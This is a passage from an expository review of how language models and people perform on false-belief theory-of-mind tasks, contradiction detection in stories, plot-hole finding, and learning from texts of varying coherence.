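Kosinski then rewrote the tasks and added controls in which the character has a true belief, for instance because someone has told her what the bag contains. Each task now had eight stories, each with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to pass a task, which random guessing between two answers would achieve about once in 65,000 attempts. text-davinci-003's score fell to 60% after the rewriting and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as well as six-year-old children in earlier studies of false belief, although those studies generally used less strict scoring.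 The early results had greatly overstated what text-davinci-003 could do, but GPT-4 was clearly not just answering as if every character were mistaken.

### Other demands in the altered stories

A model might fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing, rather than because it can't represent beliefs. Kosinski made this objection, and Ullman later accepted a version of it in Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They point out that altered stories can require extra reasoning about physical things, and that extra sentences can mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may reasonably infer that the label matters.

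Some of Ullman's wording has this problem. In one version, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. But the story ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. A careful reader could take that as a hint that John is wrong about where the cat is.

People find the alterations difficult too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that both people and models scored almost perfectly on standard false belief stories. But a separate group of 757 people failed on half of the altered versions. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than people, so the difficulty of the stories doesn't explain all of the models' errors.

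Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find which step was missing from GPT-4's reasoning. In their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time, and adding to the story that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Its accuracy rose to 40% when Anna also looked at the container, and to 90% when she looked and recognised what was inside. It was only 27% when she recognised what the label said instead of what was inside.

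Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. The comparison with the label rules out the story's extra length as the main reason for the improvement. However, stating that Anna recognises the contents nearly gives the answer away. The improvement shows that GPT-4 could use information about what Anna knew, but this version of the story doesn't test the harder task of working that out from the scene.

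### How newer models do

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests models on new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that they could not simply recall the originals. The last column of the table gives the average score of GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reasoned before answering. A response scored 1 if its answers and reasoning were right, and 0.5 if it was partly right.

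| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong belief, text-davinci-003 | Average score, four newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 0.94 |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 0.81 |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 0.94 |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 0.88 |
| The two containers in the room are transparent | 94% | 0.13 |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0.00 |
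| The mover tells the absent character | 97% | 1.00 |
| The question is about the mover | 99% | not reported |

The newer models answered most of the altered labelled-bag stories correctly, but almost always failed when the absent character should have been able to see the moved object on returning. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and R1 scored full marks on the transparent bag and zero on the transparent containers.

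Part of the trouble may be which moment in the story the question refers to. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude concluded that Adu would return and look on the chest. Adu should believe the flower is on the chest until he enters the room and can see the suitcase, so a fair question has to make clear whether it is about his belief before or after that point.

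In its explanation, Claude also called the story a "classic false belief task", which suggests that a familiar pattern may have misled it. Pang, Pang and colleagues had argued in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025) that a model trained specifically on such tasks would see false beliefs where there were none.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from another test, with reworded stories, that show a similar tendency. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions right. With high effort, it got 99.5% and 28.5%. The average was 64.0% both times, so the extra reasoning shifted errors from false-belief to true-belief questions without reducing the total. By contrast, o1 improved on true-belief questions with more effort and remained nearly perfect on false-belief ones.

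In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where a character would wrongly expect an object, and none to the object's real location. GPT-4o often chose the real location. In some versions of the test, it also chose the container that now stood where the right one had been. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes leading models' performance as brittle when a test's format changes slightly. The table includes none of the strongest models of December 2026, which may do better.

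### Questions about the rest of the scene

An experimenter can keep a story and ask more about it, rather than altering it and risking new difficulties. Rivière and colleagues did this with 192 passages based on 12 templates. Each template has 16 versions, which vary in four ways: whether the absent character knows about the move, whether the final sentence contains "thinks" or describes an action, which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. The last two variations prevent a reader from scoring above chance by always choosing the first or last location mentioned.

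They compared the probabilities that models gave to the starting and final locations as the next word. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2 and four of Pythia, because the developers of both families have released copies saved at many points during training. Performance depended on both model size and the amount of training text. All the Pythia models and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed near chance. The two larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved only late in training, after trillions of tokens. The largest Pythia model had done well on Drożdż and Heilbron's tidying stories, so success at tracking objects doesn't guarantee success at tracking beliefs.

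The rest of the analysis focuses on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which was also among the best of 41 open models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). This table shows how often it preferred the starting location, which is the garage in David's story. The figures are averages over its training before any tuning, not its final scores.

| Final sentence | David doesn't know about the move | David saw the move |
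|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 49.7% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 21.9% |

A perfect reader would have 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Whether David knew about the move shifted the model's answers in the right direction, by 18 percentage points in the first row and 8 in the second. The word "thinks" had a larger effect, raising the preference for the garage by 38 points when David was mistaken and 28 when he wasn't. Much of the model's success on false beliefs after "thinks" therefore came from a preference for the starting location, which was wrong when David had seen the move.

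"Thinks" is a *non-factive* verb, which means that a writer can use it without being committed to the belief being true. Writers often choose "thinks" over "knows" when someone may be mistaken, so a model trained to predict text could easily learn to expect an error after "thinks". That expectation may be sensible for ordinary prose, but the model can't use it to work out what David saw.

Rivière and colleagues then replaced David with Marta in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself in every version, so the answer should always be "fridge". When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model gave a higher probability to the garage. It also leaned further towards the garage when David didn't know about the move. The estimated effects were 3.19 for "thinks" and 1.35 for David's ignorance, in base-2 logarithms of the odds, which means multiplying the odds of "garage" by about 9 and 2.5.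 (The printed coefficients have minus signs that don't fit their stated baselines, but the accompanying description makes the direction clear.)

A coherent situation model connects each belief to the person who holds it and the events that person witnessed. Marta put the wine in the fridge herself, so she should expect to find it there whether David is in the kitchen or at the shop. If David's absence changes a language model's answer about Marta, that answer must depend at least partly on something other than what Marta did and saw. The language model may represent that somebody is mistaken without reliably connecting the mistake to David. The usual meaning of "thinks" might justify the first effect, but not this one.

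### Plain facts and what they control for

The model might have done badly on the belief questions because it hadn't followed the story. Rivière and colleagues checked this by adding four questions about plain facts to each of the 192 passages, making 768 new items. Two asked where the object was at the start and at the end, and two asked who had put it in each place.

The model generally learned to track locations earlier in training than beliefs, and answered questions about locations more accurately. It also did well when asked who had moved the object to its final location. But it couldn't reliably identify who had put the object in its first location, because it tended to name the mover for both questions. Rewording the questions to match each other more closely didn't remove this bias. The good score on questions about the mover is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since always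 naming that character would get all of these questions right.

These results rule out a simple failure to track where the object went. They also make the model's correct answers about David harder to interpret. His false belief depends on the fact that he put the wine in the garage, yet the model often couldn't identify him as the person who put it there. This suggests that the model reached its correct answers about his belief in some other way, though it may represent the fact correctly and still complete the sentence wrongly because of a bias.

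When a model gets a story's facts right but a character's belief wrong, the problem is more likely to be tracking perspectives than understanding the story. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting with true-belief stories to separate these two problems.

Controls are much more useful if the experimenter scores them together. For the wine story, a small set would be:

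| Question | David is out during the move | David watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the wine? | fridge | fridge |
| Where does Marta think it is? | fridge | fridge |
| Where does David think it is? | garage | fridge |

A reader who always answers "fridge" gets five of the six right, as does one who assumes both characters hold the same false belief whenever David misses the move. Only a reader who tracks the two characters' beliefs separately gets all six, so the set should earn a single point, given only when every answer is right. Rivière and colleagues report no human results for their questions about Marta. People should answer them too, because "Marta thinks" might also make some people hesitate.

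### What a pass leaves undecided

Even six correct answers could depend on what a model learned about similar stories in training. Ullman worried that any published collection of alterations would become training material, so that later models could pass without learning a general method. New wording helps, but a model may still have learned the pattern behind the stories. A model can also get the answer from familiar associations. Hu and colleagues describe a story in which someone moves a fork from the kitchen to the bedroom. A model might predict that the fork's owner will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Swapping the two locations would expose this, as Kosinski's reversed stories did.

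A pass also doesn't show that the model treats a belief differently from any other outdated record. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model used some of the same internal components for false beliefs and false photographs. A photograph of the wine in the garage becomes "false" once Marta moves the bottle. The paper leaves open whether the model also has components specific to beliefs.

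That question matters a great deal for a claim about theory of mind, but less for a claim about situation models. A reader who can keep David's outdated view apart from the real scene has represented something important about the situation, even if the same method would work for a photograph.

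## Noticing changes and contradictions in a story

A question about David or the wine can make a reader work something out for the first time, so a right answer doesn't show what the reader had in mind while reading. Psychologists avoid this problem by timing people. In a reading-time experiment, a computer shows a story one sentence or one word at a time, and the reader presses a key to see the next. In a recognition-speed experiment, the story breaks off, a word appears, and the reader presses a key to say whether the story contained it. A fast response suggests the reader was still thinking about what the word refers to.

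*Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension* (Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, 1987) used both measures. In one story, John does some warm-up exercises, then either puts on or takes off his sweatshirt and goes jogging. The next sentences are about John and don't mention the sweatshirt. When "sweatshirt" then appeared as a test word, readers recognised it faster if John was wearing it. In another experiment, readers were also faster to read a later sentence that referred back to such an object if the character still had it.

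Both versions mention the sweatshirt equally far back, and the two texts are equivalent as sets of propositions. So a reader who remembered only the text should find the word "sweatshirt" equally easy to recognise after either version.

It is less clear what kind of model produces the difference. In *The Representation of Space in Mental Models derived from Text*, Langston, Kramer and Glenberg tested whether closeness alone makes an object's name easier to recognise. In one text, Sam puts a castle in his aquarium, a plastic diver to the right of it and a rock under the diver. He then puts seaweed either to the left of the rock, which is directly beneath the castle, or to the right, which is further away. If readers pictured something like a scale drawing, they should recognise "castle" more easily when the seaweed is beneath it. They found no consistent advantage in seven experiments, with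 differences ranging from 54 milliseconds in the predicted direction to 54 in the opposite one.

Langston and colleagues conclude that readers can represent a layout, but probably in terms of connections and functions rather than distances. On this view, readers keep the sweatshirt in mind because John is wearing it. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a study that fits this explanation, in which readers recognised "pushpin" faster when the main character might step on the pin than when there was no such risk.

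### When the situation changes

In 1995, Zwaan and two colleagues proposed the *event-indexing model*, a general account of what readers keep track of. It assumes that readers track five aspects of each new event: time, place, cause, goal and character. An event is easy to add to the situation model if it continues the story in all five respects, and becomes harder to add as more of them change.

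Suppose Ana's story continues with "She felt along the shelf for the tin." The time, place and character stay the same, and her search for the key explains the action. If the story instead continues with "A week later, a dentist in Lisbon bought a boat," the time, place and character all change and nothing earlier explains the action, so readers should slow down there.

Reading-time evidence supports this account for only two of the five headings. Zwaan and Radvansky report that readers slowed down when the time changed and when an event had no causal link to what came before. The two effects were additive, so if one change added 50 milliseconds and the other 80, both together would add about 130. A second study repeated the result. The case for place is the weakest, because Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers keep track of spatial information unless asked to.

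How quickly readers recognise a word from earlier in a story gives some evidence of whether they track time and goals. In one experiment, a story about a reception jumped forward by a moment, an hour or a day. Readers recognised a word from before the jump faster after "a moment later" than after the other two phrases, which did not differ reliably. The reception could still be going on after an hour, so readers seem to have registered the gap itself rather than a change of scene. Goals, by contrast, can stay relevant for a long time. If a character decides to knit a sweater, readers can easily retrieve that goal until she finishes it.

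A sentence that jumps forward in time may also contain less predictable words, and people read unpredictable words more slowly even without a situation model. To rule this out, an experimenter has to time the same sentence in two different stories.

### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien did this in 1993. Their best-known story works as follows:

1. The reader meets Mary, who is going out to eat.
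2. One version describes her as a vegetarian, and the other as a fan of junk food.
3. Several sentences about other things follow, so that the description is no longer fresh in the reader's mind.
4. Both versions then say that Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries, and the computer times how long the reader takes over that sentence.

The measure is a simple difference:

contradiction effect = reading time after "vegetarian" − reading time after "junk food"

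Readers took longer to read that Mary ordered a cheeseburger when the story had earlier described her as a vegetarian. Nobody had asked them to look for contradictions, and ordering a cheeseburger makes sense in a restaurant, so they must have connected the sentence with the description of Mary several sentences earlier.

That connection could be quite shallow. O'Brien and Jerome Myers explain the effect by *resonance*, in which each new word automatically activates related information in memory and the reader slows down when the two clash. "Cheeseburger" clashes with "vegetarian" whether or not the reader has a model of Mary's dinner. A third version of the story helps to separate the two explanations:

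| What the story says about Mary | Do the words clash? | Is there a contradiction? | How people read the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves junk food | no | no | normally |
| She is a strict vegetarian | yes | yes | more slowly |
| She is a vegetarian who eats meat when out with friends | yes | no | somewhat more slowly |

People read the third version more slowly than the first, but faster than the second. If they responded only to the situation, they would read the third as quickly as the first. Reading time therefore seems to reflect both the situation and the associations of words the reader has met.

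An experiment with a different kind of contradiction gives stronger evidence for a situation model. Stewart, Kidd and Haigh (2009), in *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies*, had 30 people read 16 short stories one word at a time. In one, a singer starts a song at either the side or the centre of the stage. After three more sentences about the song, she moves to the centre. This makes no sense if she is already there, and in that version people slowed down at the words naming where she moved.

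Word association predicts the opposite result, because "the centre of the stage" in the contradictory version repeats a phrase from the first sentence and so should be easier to read. Readers have to know where Carly is to find the phrase odd. Only a quarter of the stories were followed by a question, and none of the questions were about the contradictions, so the experiment gave readers no reason to check her position.

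Stewart and colleagues mainly wanted to know when readers notice a contradiction. In an earlier study by Guzman and Klin, readers took 55 milliseconds longer on the line with the contradiction, but that difference was not statistically significant. The slowdown was reliable only on the next line, as if readers checked the whole sentence once they reached the end. Stewart and colleagues timed single words and found the slowdown at the contradiction itself, both for places and for character traits. Readers seem to compare new words with the earlier story almost at once.

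### How much readers infer

Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued in 1992 that readers infer very little unless they have a special goal. According to their *minimalist hypothesis*, readers automatically make only two kinds of inference: those based on information that comes to mind quickly and easily, and those needed for *local coherence*, which means connecting a sentence with the one or two before it. Their opponents, the *constructionists*, held that readers routinely look for an explanation that fits the whole story.

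The result for Mary's order seems to favour the constructionists. The sentence fits easily into the restaurant scene, so readers don't need to recall her diet to keep the story locally coherent. A minimalist can answer that "cheeseburger" brings "vegetarian" to mind without effort, as resonance would predict, and that the minimalist hypothesis allows for this. The result counts against the view that readers never use information from earlier in a story, but McKoon and Ratcliff hadn't proposed that view.

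*Minimalism versus constructionism*, a reply to McKoon and Ratcliff, objects that they made an older theory less testable by hedging it. That criticism seems fair as long as nobody specifies in advance which information is easy to retrieve. The reply also argues that local coherence often depends on a model of the situation. For example, readers of "The ball hit the window and it broke" need to know something about balls and windows to tell which one "it" refers to. Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994) also criticised the hypothesis in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*.

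Experiments on particular inferences support a view between the two positions. Zwaan and Radvansky cite several studies in which readers linked an event to a cause given much earlier, even when they could have linked it to the previous sentence. But people who read that Norm pounded a nail into a wall don't routinely infer a hammer. The inferences people make also depend on what they are reading for. In one experiment, people who read that Terry was unhappy with his dental health and phoned the dentist were quicker to answer that dentists require appointments than people who read that he was unhappy with his dental bill. The difference disappeared when the readers were proofreading.

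### Errors that people miss

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson, who described this *Moses illusion* in 1981, found that people made the mistake even when they read the question aloud and had no time pressure. People do notice if the question names Richard Nixon, so they must be checking the name to some extent, but Moses is similar enough to Noah that they miss the error.

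A sentence can also contradict itself. In 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where the authorities should bury "the surviving dead" after an air crash, and only about a quarter noticed the contradiction.

Readers make similar errors with grammar. A *garden-path sentence* leads them into an interpretation that later words rule out, as in "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed," where Anna is dressing herself. Kiel Christianson and colleagues reported in 2001 that people often understood that the baby had spit up but still said yes when asked whether Anna had dressed the baby. They had kept the wrong interpretation alongside the right one. People can misread even a short passive sentence. They said that "The dog was bitten by the man" described something plausible more than a quarter of the time.

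"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many readers but has no coherent meaning, because it starts comparing numbers of people and never gives a second number. Experiments on such sentences usually measure how acceptable they sound, not how often readers notice the problem. The sentences sound better when the event can happen more than once, which suggests that readers instead compare how often people have been to Russia.

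Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues explain these errors with the *good-enough* account of reading. On this account, people often build a representation just accurate enough for what they are doing, relying partly on what usually happens. Men rarely bite dogs, so a hurried reader may take a sentence about a man biting a dog to mean that the dog bit the man.

Readers can slow down at a contradiction in one story and miss one in the next, but an average reading time doesn't show this. If a quarter of readers took 400 milliseconds longer over Mary's order and the rest noticed nothing, the average would rise by 100 milliseconds, just as it would if every reader had noticed a little and taken 100 milliseconds longer.

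### Contradictions inside and outside a language model

A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it doesn't slow down at surprising text as a person does. The nearest equivalent to reading time is the probability the model gives to a sentence, since people tend to read less predictable words more slowly. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used this measure to run the contradiction test on six open models. They took 18 pairs of stories from a reading experiment by Rizzella and O'Brien and wrote seven more with help from Claude. The two stories in a pair have the same beginning, ending and target sentence, but the target contradicts an earlier passage in only one of them.

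They compared internal measures of each model with the model's own reports. For the internal measures, they calculated the perplexity of the target sentence and trained a probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether the story was coherent. They applied the probe at the end of the target sentence and at the end of the story. For the reports, they had each model rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7 and judge the statement that the story seemed coherent as true or false. The first four columns of figures in the table give the percentage of stories that each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

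| Model | Perplexity | Probe at target | Probe at end | Coherence answers | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 85.0 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 94.2 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | 95.8 | 81.7 | 70.7 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
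| Qwen3 8B | 77.2 | 84.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The probes were at least 80% accurate at the contradiction. Yet four of the six models rated the incoherent stories less than one point below the coherent ones on average, and Qwen2.5 7B rated the two almost the same. The last two models in the table reason in writing before they answer. De Langis and colleagues conclude that this made little difference, which is true of R1-Distill-Llama. But Qwen3 lowered its rating by 1.17 points, more than any other model except the largest Llama. Qwen3 is also newer than Qwen2.5, so the improvement may not come from the reasoning.

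De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may detect a contradiction but no longer represent it by the end of the story. They point out that the 70-billion-parameter Llama had both the best probe result at the end and the most clearly separated ratings. But Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe accuracy at the end and separated the ratings by only 0.68 points, while Qwen3 had a larger separation despite a much weaker probe result. A model can also attend to earlier tokens when it answers, so the information doesn't have to be present at the last one.

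They also report that the models were more sensitive to broken settings than to broken character traits. In one setting story, Tim puts on old faded jeans for a formal restaurant. The raw perplexities seem to support this. For the larger Llama, the contradiction raised perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7 in the trait stories and from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories. But the target sentences in the setting stories were already harder to predict, so a ratio gives a fairer comparison:

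log(perplexity with contradiction ÷ perplexity without) = average fall in log probability per token

For this model, the ratios are 1.86 for traits and 1.96 for settings. Across the six models they average about 1.81 and 1.87, and two of the models have a higher ratio for traits, so traits and settings hardly differ by this measure. The probes also did better on settings, which is better evidence, but only ten pairs of stories were of that type.

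The claim that people show no such difference is weaker still. De Langis and colleagues found that people spent about 1,968 milliseconds on the target sentences in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories. These are overall reading times, and the human experiment had too little data to compare how much a contradiction lengthened them in each kind of story.

### A failure to notice or a poor question

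The gap between the internal measures and the ratings could mean that the models register only that "cheeseburger" is an unlikely word after "vegetarian", without understanding the contradiction. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity and the probes could reflect surprise, and that their stories can't separate a surprising event from an incoherent one. The story in which Mary eats meat when out with friends would help separate them, because "cheeseburger" is still surprising but her order makes sense. Carly's story would help too, since the repeated phrase should make the contradictory sentence more predictable to a model that relies on the wording.

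The rating question has its own problems. One of its three wordings asked the model to rate the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence. A story with one odd sentence is still mostly coherent, so a rating of 6 out of 7 may be reasonable. The internal measures also had an advantage, because the experimenters chose where to apply the probe and trained it on labelled examples, whereas the model had to identify which of many sentences mattered.

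People can fail in much the same way. Someone who answers "two" to the Moses question knows the right name but doesn't use it. De Langis and colleagues compared the models with people's reading times but not their ratings, so we can't tell how far apart an attentive person would rate the two versions.

A more direct question would reduce the ambiguity. The experimenter could ask whether anything Mary does conflicts with what the story says about her, and give credit only if the reader identifies both the order and the diet. The reader would also have to answer no for the other two versions. A model that failed this test despite a strong internal signal would have a more serious problem than one that gave a generous rating.

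A better question might not help all six models, though. While judging one story, Qwen3 treated it as puzzling that a character called Bill did extra workouts before and after his walks, which isn't a contradiction. Errors like this suggest that some of the models couldn't reliably tell an inconsistency from a harmless detail. For the larger models, it's unclear from the evidence whether the problem lay in their understanding or in the rating scale.

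### Plot holes

A *plot hole* is an inconsistency that breaks a story's own logic, and finding one usually requires general knowledge as well as memory of the text. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) created plot holes in short stories, mostly old tales and legends. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to divide each story into three acts, choose a fact from the first act and rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. After an automatic check, at least three people judged each result, and about 70% of the stories passed.

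The final test has 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 unaltered originals, averaging 731 words. A harder set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words. Readers must say whether a story has a plot hole. For the stricter score, they must also identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence it contradicts. Nine undergraduates studying English took the test on 50 of the shorter stories.

| Reader | Short: hole or not | Short: right place | Long: hole or not | Long: right place |
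|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| English students | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

Even people who were looking for errors judged about a quarter of the stories wrongly. They rarely saw a plot hole where there was none, but they overlooked details. The models more often misread the story. They treated a character's bluff as an inconsistency, miscounted the characters who were still alive, or flagged magic in a fairy tale as an error. In one story, a character says he won't try any suit more than once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction when he tried on several suits.

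More reasoning didn't reliably help. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy at judging whether a short story had a plot hole from 55% to 63%, but its score on a stricter measure fell from 52% to 47%. A simpler program that checked every pair of sentences for contradictions scored 53% on the first measure and 4% on the stricter one, so the task can't be solved by looking at sentences out of context.

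A model could still take two shortcuts. Only the stories with plot holes contain passages that GPT-4-turbo rewrote, so a model might detect the change of style. The originals are old published stories, so a model that remembers one could notice that an event has changed without seeing that it contradicts anything. Some of the originals may also contain plot holes, and a reader who correctly identified one would lose a point.

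The fully rewritten story, which the method already produces, is a better control. It has the same second and third acts as the flawed story, but its first act agrees with them. Comparing the two would apply Albrecht and O'Brien's design to a whole story, because a reader would see the same rewritten passages in both and would have to remember the first act to tell which was inconsistent.

All the models in the table date from 2024, and their results on the longer stories are probably out of date. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, correctly answered most questions about changing facts in whole novels, although the questions specified which fact to look for, unlike a plot-hole test.

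Sclar and colleagues also looked for plot holes in stories written by models. Their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check of its answers, reported errors in 31% of a set of original fairy tales and in at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. In one original, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. The summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the brothers, so the dragon should still be asleep when he chases the prince. The percentages are rough because the detector misjudged about 26% of the short test stories, but this summary clearly omits what woke the dragon.

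## Using what was read to solve new problems

Finding a plot hole requires a reader to compare parts of a text. In a harder test, the reader has to use the text to solve a problem it never mentions. This test is based on Walter Kintsch's 1994 distinction between remembering a text and learning from it. A reader who remembers a text can reproduce or paraphrase it, while one who has learned from it can use its information in a new setting. In Kintsch's theory, a good textbase is enough for remembering, but learning requires readers to connect the text with what they already know, as they do when they build a situation model.

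Take a short passage about a pond:

> Fertiliser from the fields washes into the pond and feeds the algae. The algae multiply and then die. Bacteria break down the dead algae and use up the oxygen in the water, so the fish suffocate. Reeds at the edge take up some of the fertiliser, and a fountain mixes air back into the water.

Researchers commonly ask three kinds of question about such a passage:

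| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based | What do the bacteria break down? | Dead algae |
| Bridging | Why is the fertiliser bad for the fish? | It leads to more dead algae, and their decay uses up oxygen |
| New problem | The owner poisons all the algae at once to save the fish. What could go wrong? | The fish could suffocate as the algae decay |

One sentence of the passage answers the first question, while the second requires the reader to link several sentences. The third describes an event that isn't in the passage. A reader who remembers only that algae are bad for fish will expect the poison to help, which is wrong. The same reader would correctly answer a question about what happens when the farmer uses less fertiliser, so that question would be a much weaker test.

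A reader could solve the poison problem with rules instead of a situation model, but would still have to combine the statements and apply them to a new case.

In a drawing test, readers draw a map of a place described in a text. Suppose the text says that a mill is north of a bridge and an inn is east of the mill. To draw the map, readers have to place the inn in relation to the bridge, although the text never states that relation. The experimenter can then score only the unstated relations. Readers should draw from memory, because with the text in view they can add one landmark per sentence without combining the relations in their heads. The score should depend on whether the inn is north-east of the bridge, not on how neat the map is.

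In a sorting test, the reader groups the important concepts from a text. After reading about a pond, someone who understood the text might group fertiliser, algae and bacteria because they all contribute to the loss of oxygen, while someone who didn't might group algae, bacteria and reeds because they are living things.

### When a less helpful text teaches more

If solving new problems and sorting depend on a situation model, and recall depends mainly on the textbase, something that helps one might harm the other. *Are Good Texts Always Better* (McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch, 1996) reports an experiment of this kind, which varied a text's *coherence*, meaning how clearly it showed the connections between its ideas. The experiment varied both local coherence and global coherence, which concerns how each part relates to the overall topic.

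In the first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. They did better with versions that were globally coherent and explained more. The second experiment used four versions of a text, combining high or low local coherence with high or low global coherence, and took account of readers' prior knowledge of the subject. In both experiments, the students recalled the text freely, answered written questions and sorted key words. McNamara treated free recall and text-based questions as measures of the textbase, and inference questions, problem solving and sorting as measures of the situation model.

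Readers who knew little about the subject benefited from a coherent text, while knowledgeable readers benefited from the least coherent version, mainly on measures of the situation model. McNamara's explanation is that a poorly written text forces knowledgeable readers to work out the missing connections themselves.

Davis (2006), in *Effects of Text Markers and Familiarity on Component Structures of Text-Based Representations*, describes what this work involves, drawing on research by Bruce Britton and Sami Gülgöz. The reader first has to notice a gap, then hold the information on both sides of it in mind, along with any relevant knowledge, and form a link. If the pond passage said only "The algae multiply and then die. The oxygen runs out," a reader who knew about decay could supply the bacteria, but one who didn't would have two unconnected facts and might not notice that anything was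 missing.

A text's coherence also changes what a question tests. "Why do the fish die?" is a text-based question if the text states that they die because bacteria use up the oxygen, but a bridging question if that explanation is missing. This difference should make questions easier after the coherent version, so it can't explain why knowledgeable readers did better after the less coherent one.

### Why opposite movements matter

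A low score on new problems is hard to interpret by itself. The problems may have been too difficult, or the readers may have been tired. Comparing the scores with recall doesn't help much if recall is also low, because poor attention would affect both.

Two measures that move in opposite directions are more informative. Suppose a single quantity u, such as how well someone has taken in the text, determines both scores:

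recall score = f(u)

problem-solving score = g(u)

Better understanding should never lower a reader's recall or problem-solving score, so if both scores depended only on a single level of understanding, a change to the text could not raise one and lower the other. But suppose that knowledgeable readers recall 70% of a coherent text and solve 40% of the new problems, while similar readers recall 60% of a less coherent text and solve 55%. A single level of understanding cannot explain both differences, so the two tests must depend on at least partly different things.

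A gain on one measure with no change on the other is much weaker evidence. If nearly everyone can already answer the text-based questions, those scores can't rise even if understanding does. Comparing the sizes of the two gains isn't enough either, since the difference between a 15-point gain on one test and a 5-point gain on the other may reflect only how hard the questions were.

Correlations between test scores have been less helpful in separating the skills that make up comprehension. Davis describes a dispute that began in 1941, when a factor analysis (a method of finding out whether sets of scores share a common source) suggested several separate reading skills. Researchers who later reanalysed the same data by slightly different methods found only one.

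Even a clear reversal wouldn't show that the second measure specifically reflects a situation model. Readers of a difficult text might spend more time thinking about its main points and less time memorising details. That is close to McNamara's own explanation, but it would help to know whether the benefit disappears when readers spend the same time on each idea.

### Whether the reversal holds up

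Accounts of the early results differ. Ozuru, Dempsey and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Text Cohesion on Comprehension of Biology Texts*, write that the first studies consistently found that knowledgeable readers did worse with coherent texts, particularly on deeper measures. Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, found three patterns on the situation-model measures in the same studies. In some comparisons, coherence had no effect. In others, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text and other readers were unaffected. Only some showed the full reversal, in which knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text and other readers did better with the more coherent one.

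A 2001 experiment by McNamara poses a more serious problem. Ozuru and colleagues report that knowledgeable readers again did worse with the more coherent text, but this time only on text-based questions. If the disadvantage can appear on either kind of measure, it can't reliably show that one of them depends on a situation model.

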